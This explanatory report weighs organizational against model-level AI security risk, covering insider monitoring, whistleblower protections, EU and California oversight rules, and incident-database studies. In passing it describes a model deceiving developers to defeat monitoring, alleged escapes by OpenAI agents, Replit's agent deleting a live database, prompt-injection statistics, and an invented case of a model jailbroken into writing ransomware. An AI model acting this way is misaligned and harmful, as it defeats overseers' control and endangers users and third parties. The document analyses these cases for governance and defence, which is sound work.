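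Monitoring can also deter employees from reporting wrongdoing. Suppose software watches 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and that it detects a thief 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff in a year. It will flag about 20 honest people and at most one thief. An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing is likely to be among the 20, because opening unfamiliar documents and copying them looks much the same whether the person plans to contact a competitor or a regulator. Employees who know this may stay silent. At level 4, RAND adds reviews of what staff publish and rules about reporting personal relationships, which would make employees more afraid to speak up.

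Defenders of monitoring can answer that whistleblowers also need secure systems, since the danger they want to report may be a theft or a tampered model. RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2 and behavioural monitoring at level 3, which seems the right order. A company can also keep its reporting channel outside the monitored systems and require two people, one from outside the security team, to approve any search of an individual's records. Employees may not trust these promises, but they have more reason to if the law gives them a remedy when the company breaks one.

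Monitoring models also costs money. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, a share that a competitor without such monitoring could use for a larger model. Voluntary measures this expensive are hard to sustain unless rivals have to adopt them too.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that a human overseer can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Another article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties address much of what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access and causal power, but they do not deal directly with an overseer who has been bribed or threatened.

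Article 14 also contains a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. The 0.25% calculated earlier depends on the independence that "separately" requires.

These duties are not yet binding. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, an amending regulation postponed the duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job or university applicants, to 2 December 2027, and the remaining ones to August 2028. It left the content of the oversight duties unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year when the act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*,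 considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticizes the amendments for only giving the EU more time.

An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system under these rules, so even in 2028 Article 14 would not generally govern the people who read flagged conversations at OpenAI or Anthropic. The developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU could enforce from 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

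The code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 gives those developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, and each signatory decides which others to expect. The chapter also calls for measures against social engineering, tight control of access to weights, checks on staff who have that access, and independent reviews of whether the security works. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

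### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight. They must not make materially false statements about their compliance. A large developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

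A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical incident is narrow. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
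- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most of the organizational attacks and accidents described so far would fall outside this list. If an insider stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it to California, but a signatory of the European code would have to report it within five days. The unapproved edits to Grok's prompt, the recorder in OpenAI's conference room and the unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview also caused no known deaths or injuries. Reports under California's law therefore mainly cover disasters, although organizations learn more often from less serious failures.

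In November 2026, California used its older unfair-competition and nuisance laws to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack from the victim. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations.

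### Who may report a danger

SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, such as a false statement about the safety framework. It also protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

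Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally, so a chief executive accused of being the insider would not receive that report.

LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the law. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, as does a risk of hundreds of deaths from many separate incidents. The definition also excludes human-directed cyberattacks, so it would poorly fit the case of an employee who suspects that an executive plans to misuse a model. Such an employee might do better to report that the company's published statements are false.

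Monitoring software could also reveal who wrote an anonymous internal report. Employees may use the internal channel in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be identified and have no protection. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue at which a company counts as large, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

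The most serious gap for organizational attacks is that SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or the staff of outside testing firms, unless a court decides that a long-term contractor is really an employee. Many of the people who label data, test unreleased models and answer support requests are in these groups, and they may be the first to notice that something is wrong. EU whistleblower law, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, does protect contractors and people who work for suppliers.

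## How much of the risk lies in the organization rather than the model?

Call-backs, compartmentalization and outside assessors compete for funding with work on the model, and the right split depends partly on where attacks succeed. Security professionals often say that attackers prefer to target people and procedures rather than technology. The Twitter, Coinbase and Mythos forum group cases seem to support this, but a collection of cases about organizations would almost inevitably do so. Testing the claim requires counts that could also have shown attackers favoring technology.

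### Two studies behind the claim

Academic attacks on machine learning often use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that actual attackers use much simpler tactics. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. A security company also gave them data from its detector of phishing websites, which could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages in July 2022. Most of those pages looked unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks that were decades old.

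Apruzzese and colleagues also present evidence on the effort that attacks take. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method, yet research papers rarely consider such effort. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave any cost in dollars.

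The phishing sample that Apruzzese and colleagues studied is decent evidence that attackers choose simple methods over mathematically sophisticated ones. It doesn't compare attacks on models with attacks on people, because a phishing page that fools a detector is still an attack on the model. The sample also included only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove that attackers don't use the sophisticated methods.

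In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to language models. They drew on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. They report that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based attacks, and that some weaknesses lie in the ordinary software around a model. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the products were models, and the rest were apps, features, plugins and AI assistants.

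Those figures count products that Microsoft tested, not attacks by criminals. A product-testing team does not normally bribe a help desk or forge an executive's order, so it could not have discovered whether those methods are easier. The simple method used instead of a gradient-based attack is usually a prompt, which still targets the model. The review is therefore at least as good evidence that attackers target the model as that they target the organization around it.

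### What incident databases count

Incident databases at least cover real events. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares nine collections that ranged from 31 to more than 16,600 entries in July 2026. Most of them rely on media articles instead of reports from the organizations involved. Their size also depends on what counts as an entry. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so counting reports instead of incidents would quadruple the total.

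*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents from that database, all reported between May and November 2025. Misuse made up 61%, unreliable outputs 27% and supply-chain problems 5%. *RiskNet* (2026), which classifies incidents from news reports, put 18% under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 12% under fraud and manipulation, and 9% under security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems.

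Treating "supply chain" as the organization's share of the risk and "misuse" as the model's is misleading, because "misuse" describes what somebody did with an AI system, not how they got past its safeguards. The term would cover both a scammer who used an ordinary account and met no safeguard, and one who used an account that a deceived employee had exempted from the filters.

*Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) attributes about 26% of AI privacy risks to "insider threat" and calls human error the most significant single factor, at 9.45%. These figures seem to implicate the organization, but they are shares of mentions in 45 studies. All 45 studies mentioned human error, out of roughly 476 mentions of any risk, which gives the 9.45%. That percentage shows that researchers agree human error is worth mentioning, but it doesn't measure how many breaches human error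 causes.

### The study of 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, studied whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems cause. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. A language model assigned each incident one of 24 types of harm, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports with the US securities regulator before and after it. In half of these, neither the last filing before the incident nor the first one after it disclosed that type of harm as a risk.

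This data can't be used to isolate organizational causes. The labels record the type of harm, who suffered it, which company provided or used the system, and the "layer" at which the harm arose: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, or its effects on society. About 58% of the matched incidents fall in the capability layer, but that figure doesn't measure the model's share of the blame. For example, the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support assistant are labeled as a security vulnerability in the interaction layer, and neither label shows that a check outside the model had failed.

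Matching also changed the mix of incidents. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones, largely because records of malicious use often don't name a company that provided or used the system. Matching also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The study was designed to examine what companies tell investors and is strong evidence about that, but it is very weak evidence about how attackers get in.

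### Why the public record is lopsided

In their filings, companies reported only 33 (1.7%) of the 1,901 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' study. The public learns about the others mainly through journalists, victims, researchers or courts, and an attack on an organization may involve none of these. A theft like Linwei Ding's can go unnoticed for months or forever, while a screenshot of a chatbot's alarming answer can reach a journalist within minutes.

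Prompt attacks are also easy to publish. A researcher can try one on their own account and write it up the same week, but would need a company's permission to legally test whether its support staff will take a bribe. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of this bias. It covers 199 incidents in which an AI agent took a harmful action, and records how many involved prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text the agent reads.

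| Type of evidence | Incidents | With an attacker | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' demonstrations on released products | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Harm in real use | 72 | 10 | 2 |

The other 38 incidents came from developers' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns. Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations but 3% of the real harm.

The incidents Wang and colleagues collected do not show that real attackers targeted people instead of the model. The researchers included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, so they would have left out an employee who sold customer records without involving an agent. When a report named several causes, they recorded the one closest to the agent's decision. This is sensible in a study of agents, but it hides earlier causes, such as a manager who gave the agent too much access.

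Attacks on models can also go unreported. Someone who uses a clever prompt to get dangerous advice from a chatbot has no reason to tell anybody, and the developer may miss it. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks of each kind, and 60% of those on models become public but only 10% of those on organizations. Models would then be the target in 60 of the 70 known attacks, or 86%, even though they were the target in only half of all attacks. Correcting the record would require knowing both publication rates, and nobody knows either.

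*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that database counts are a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. A lower bound can show that a problem exists, but comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which true number is larger.

### The case that the model matters more

A bribed reviewer can help only the people who bribed them, and each additional person those people try to recruit might report them, but anyone can copy a prompt that works. Suppose a bribe costs $20,000 and serves one gang, while a working prompt takes 100 hours to find, at $50 an hour, and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it. The prompt then costs $5 per user, and using it requires only an ordinary account.

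Better models strengthen this argument. If a model can guide a novice through a cyberattack that used to require a skilled team, more people could do harm even if every employee is honest. If a model with public weights is good enough for an attacker's purpose, they can remove its safety training on their own computer without having to get past anyone.

Models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt attacks. Wang and colleagues built 108 tests from reported incidents and ran five current models on them. In the tests based on malicious or misleading text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of its sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. If attackers choose the cheapest route, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, more of them should turn to staff and suppliers as defenses against prompt attacks improve. The organization's share of the risk would then change over time, so a count from 2022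 would be a poor guide to 2026.

The answer probably also depends on what the attacker wants. Plenty of fraud requires only a public chatbot. But prompting a public chatbot is unlikely to give an outsider the developer's model weights or an exemption from its filters. To get those, an attacker has to break into the company's systems or get help from someone with access, who may not realize they are helping.

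### Which single change would have stopped it?

In a counterfactual test, an investigator assigns a cause by considering what would have happened if one thing had been different. In an invented example, a criminal posing as a real malware researcher asks an AI developer for reduced filters. A clerk confirms that the researcher exists and approves the request without contacting her. The model refuses the criminal's first request for ransomware but complies when he presents it as a classroom exercise. A monitor flags the conversation the next day, and a reviewer dismisses the flag because approved researchers often write malware.

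| Single change | Would the criminal still have got the ransomware? | Where the change lies |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk contacts the researcher at her published address | No | Organization |
| The ordinary filter stays on for approved users | Probably not | Organization's policy |
| The model refuses the classroom version too | No | Model |
| The reviewer escalates the flag | Yes, but he would have lost the account sooner | Organization |

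At least two changes pass the test, one in the organization and one in the model. Each failure was necessary for the incident and none was enough to cause it alone, so there is no good way to say what percentage of it was the organization's fault.

The same is true of a large collection of incidents. Suppose an organizational change alone would have stopped 50 of 100 incidents, a model change alone would have stopped 70, and 30 incidents are in both groups. Then 20 incidents needed an organizational change, 40 needed a model change, 30 could have been stopped by either, and 10 could not have been stopped by either one alone. One analyst could truthfully report that half of the risk lies in the organization, while another reports that 70% lies in the model.

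The imagined change has to be realistic. A model that refused every question about software would also have stopped the criminal, but it would be too restrictive to be useful. The test also fails when the attacker has another route. If the criminal had bought a second approved account, neither contacting the researcher nor closing the second account would have stopped him on its own. An investigator then has to consider combinations of changes. Fault trees are designed for this. They are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites an early attempt to apply them to AI incidents, but describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent.

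Wang and colleagues ran the counterfactual test as an experiment. They rebuilt each incident with and without the cause that its report blamed, then subtracted the rate of harm without the cause from the rate with it. One incident was an accident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the rebuilt version, running the software's tests erased live records because the tests and the public site shared a database. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database, the models erased nothing in 15 sessions.

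That supports blaming the shared database, a fault in how people set up the system. But requiring the user's confirmation also eliminated the harm across the incidents where Wang and colleagues tried it, and a warning that named the danger cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate to 2%. An experiment like this can confirm that a cause mattered without showing that it was the only one.

### What data would settle it

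Incident reports would first need a common coding scheme that allows several causes per incident. Bieringer and colleagues propose recording the incident separately from the weaknesses behind it, so that one incident can be linked to many weaknesses. Their scheme also records who had access to each component, which defences were in place, and whether a weakness came from a supplier's data, model or code. When three people applied it to five incidents, the overlap between their labels averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scheme became the basis for *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a standard that ETSI, a European standards body, published in March.

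Codes are useful only if someone has the facts needed to assign them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example that more detailed information could reveal whether the instructions given to human raters led to biased feedback in training. The developer can find that out, but a journalist rarely can. The developer could also state for each failed safeguard whether the technology malfunctioned, someone deceived an employee, or an employee knowingly waived the rule.

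Records of failed attacks matter as much as records of successful ones, because without them nobody can calculate how often each kind of attack works. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as one that leads to harm, so an impostor whom a clerk turned away would not count. Suppose a developer faces 1,000,000 malicious prompts a year, of which 50 succeed, and 1,000 attempts to deceive its staff, of which ten succeed. Prompts cause five times as many incidents, but an attempt to deceive the staff is 200 times as likely to succeed. A company that wants fewer incidents now should therefore focus on prompts, but incidents could increase if attackers targeted its staff more often.

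Controlled tests could measure the difficulty of each route more directly. A developer could give several red teams the same goal and budget, let them use prompts or (with the company's consent) approach its staff and suppliers, and record which route succeeded first and what it cost. Unlike Microsoft's review, this would test both routes. Because hired testers do not risk prison, the results would still not show which route criminals prefer.

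Some of the missing data may soon be collected but not made public. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Outside researchers could compare causes only if the authorities published totals for each cause.
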